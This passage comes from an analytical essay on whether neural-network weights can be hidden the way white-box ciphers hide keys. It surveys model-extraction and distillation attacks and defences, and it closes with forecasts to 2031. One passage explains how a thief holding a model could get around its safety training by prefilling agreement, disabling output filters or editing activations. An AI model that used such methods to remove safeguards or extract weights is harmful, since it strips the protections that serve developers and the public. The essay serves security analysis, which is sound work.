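Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Shen et al. (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the number and width of the layers along with the weights. They guess a layer's width and run part of the attack. If the guess is three too high, the weight lists they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Liu et al. (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recover the architecture of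 convolutional networks, even if the attacker sees only the predicted label. But label-only attacks may not scale to deep networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes neurons that are active for nearly every input, and the number of queries needed to switch one off can grow exponentially with depth.

Defences are at an early stage. Kurian and Aysu presented a training method as the first defence against these attacks, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) already reports breaking it.

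Large language models are much harder to extract. Someone who queries one over a network can recover its final layer, but no known attack recovers the rest. The final layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the scores therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the list has entries, which lets an attacker find the list's length and then the layer itself, up to an unavoidable ambiguity. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that researchers recovered this layer from OpenAI production models for less than $20 and estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Work on the attention layers is still mostly theoretical, and *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers only a simplified setting.

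Someone who holds the program can run one block of the network by itself, which a remote user cannot do. Hasan and Vassilev (2026) assume this access in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They measured how a block's output curves as its input changes. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the remaining parameters, and the image classifier with the copied block agreed with the original on more than 92% of inputs. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input width, which was 64 in this experiment. A width of 4,096 would take about 33.6 million queries for one set of measurements.

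In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked blocks from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models. With high-precision arithmetic, their copies had a median error below 1%. They say nobody has found a way to get the block outputs the attack needs from a complete model's answers. Someone with a debugger can read those outputs directly if the program handles plain values at the edges of the block, as programs using Hu and colleagues' arithmetic disguises do. Neither study tested obfuscated programs, so the attacks have not been shown to work on them. The approach would resemble Billet and colleagues' attack on a whole AES round.

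An attacker without the weights can also train her own model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), makes similar accusations against six companies. These claims come from an affected company and its government, but they suggest that approximate copies are worth considerable effort. AES can't be copied this way, because examples of its encryption don't help anyone encrypt a new block.

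### Where the defender has more freedom

A payment app has to compute AES exactly as the standard defines it, but a model's developer can keep the architecture secret and change it to suit the protection. Secrecy helps little now that attackers can recover architectures from queries or compiled code. Changing the design may help more, for instance if the developer accepts some loss of accuracy and looks for a nonlinear function that lets more secret maps through than ReLU does.

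The developer can also let the model's outputs change slightly, which would ruin a cipher. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes to a language model's scores to hide the width of its final layer. But small changes may only look effective, since Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and noise protected a block only until they adjusted the distance between their test inputs, which brought the average cosine back to about 0.91. A shipped program also has to generate its noise on the attacker's machine, where she can find the generator and turn it off, as she can with masking in ciphers. Rounding is harder to undo. With ordinary-precision arithmetic, Shi and Fu never reproduced every stored weight, although their median error stayed below 5%.

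A model also has no short secret from which everything else can be calculated. Someone who finds one round key of AES-128 can calculate all the others, but one layer of a network does not reveal the next. This gives the developer only a limited advantage, because an attacker can often attack the layers one at a time. If ArrowRevelio's running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would take about 12 minutes. A developer who generates all the secret maps from a short seed stored in the program loses the advantage entirely.

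Protecting only part of a model may be enough if the rest is useless on its own. *NNSplitter* (2023) keeps a small set of corrections secret, but Zhou and colleagues' attack defeated it. Bringer and colleagues tried a similar idea on a face recognition network with 14 million parameters. A few parameters take their correct values only if the user enters her PIN, and a wrong PIN produces other plausible-looking values. When they replaced 128 parameters, the network rejected genuine users 0.32% of the time instead of 0.24%, at the same rate of false acceptances. That loss of accuracy is probably small enough for a thief to accept, and a thief who is also the customer can enter the PIN and read the correct values from memory.

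Delaying extraction may be enough for a model that will soon be obsolete. But earlier white-box designs lasted only as long as researchers took to invent an attack, and once that attack is public, the next program of the same type may be broken in minutes.

### Copying the whole program

Code lifting is a greater problem for models than for ciphers because a stolen model is useful on its own, while a stolen film decryption program is useful only to someone who also has encrypted films. A model's size does little to prevent theft, since a 7 GB file takes about nine minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Making the program larger would slow downloads for paying customers as much as for thieves.

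Alpirez Bock and colleagues stress that even a virtual black box, an ideal that Barak and colleagues proved impossible to achieve in general, would not stop an attacker from copying the program and misusing it. External encodings don't solve this problem for a model, because its answers have to become readable on the customer's machine, and the customer can copy the decoder too. *White-box Cryptography with Device Binding* notes that EMVCo, which sets standards for card payments, recommends device binding for mobile payment, but reliable binding depends on hardware.

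Suppose that a developer did achieve perfect hiding, so that the program revealed nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The benefit would depend on what the thief wants:

| What the thief wants to do | Would perfect hiding stop her? |
|---|---|
| Run a copy | No |
| Fine-tune it | It would stop the ordinary method, but not imitation by distillation |
| Remove its safety training | It would stop removal by fine-tuning, but not every way around the training |
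| Read its weights | Yes, unless queries reveal them |

An attacker without access to the weights could still train a small model to edit the hidden model's inputs or outputs, or train a replacement on the hidden model's answers.

Cancelling maps provide a weaker kind of hiding, because a thief can fine-tune the disguised network without recovering the original weights.

Safety training is also easier to get around than to remove. A language model outputs scores for possible next tokens, and the thief's own script selects one. She can therefore begin the answer with words of agreement and let the model continue. She can also disable a separate filter that blocks some answers, or change the values between layers if she can see them. These methods may not always work. She could also use distillation, which trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs, and Anthropic says that models made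 this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Other precedents

Research on general obfuscation offers another comparison, with a similar run of failures but a different outcome. Garg and others proposed the first general candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which one such an obfuscator started from. Attackers broke many of the early candidates and the mathematical tools they relied on. But in 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, so the earlier breaks had not shown that the goal was impossible.

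This is a good reason not to treat the cipher record as a proof, but a weaker reason to expect that developers will soon hide weights in practice. Researchers in obfuscation had an exact definition of success and worked towards a proof, while most designers of white-box ciphers and weight disguises have relied on resistance to known attacks. The provable constructions are also far too slow for a large network. In 2020, Alpirez Bock and colleagues gave extreme inefficiency as one possible reason why white-box programs inspired by this research had failed in a contest. Even if a construction were fast enough, a thief could still copy the program and query it. The thief couldn't tell which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer used, but could still learn whatever can be learned from the function they all compute.

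Hardware protection has a mixed record. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to read secrets from Intel's TEE, and Intel issued updates. A chip maker can repair some flaws after the sale and revoke the credentials of vulnerable devices, but it cannot recover weights that have already leaked. Alpirez Bock and colleagues expect programs bound to hardware to be more likely to meet their security goals, partly because the attacker has fewer ways to run them. The cipher record is therefore weak evidence about a model that stays inside a TEE, but it is relevant to the disguised weights that some systems place outside it.

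### A prediction for each goal

The case against software-only hiding is strongest when the attacker doesn't need the original weights, and weakest when the attacker wants their exact values, because rounding and interchangeable neurons help the defender. The predictions below cover the five years to October 2031. The percentages are rough judgements, and all rows except the last concern software without trusted hardware.

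| Goal | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people running a copy | Hiding the weights will not achieve this | 99% | A program that fails on other machines even when attackers copy or imitate everything it can read |
| Stop imitation through queries | Hiding the weights will not achieve this | 98% | A useful model whose answers don't help anyone train a better imitation |
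| Stop fine-tuning | Experts will obtain a trainable copy of nearly equal quality within three years of a serious public test | 90% | A model with at least a billion weights that runs no more than ten times slower than normal and withstands such a test for three years |
| Keep safety training effective | This will fail no later than the protection against fine-tuning | 95% | A hidden model that still refuses dangerous requests after experts with debuggers have succeeded in fine-tuning it |
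| Keep the exact original weights secret | This will often succeed for models trained from scratch, but thieves will have working equivalents | 65% | Attacks that routinely reproduce every stored weight of such models |
| Gain time | A new type of disguise will usually last less than three years under expert attack, and later programs of the same type will fall within days | 75% | Several types that last longer, or programs that each need months of new work after the first break |
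| Keep disguised weights safe outside a TEE | Schemes that leave the TEE less than a tenth of the work will continue to fail | 80% | One such scheme that withstands three years of attacks adapted to it |
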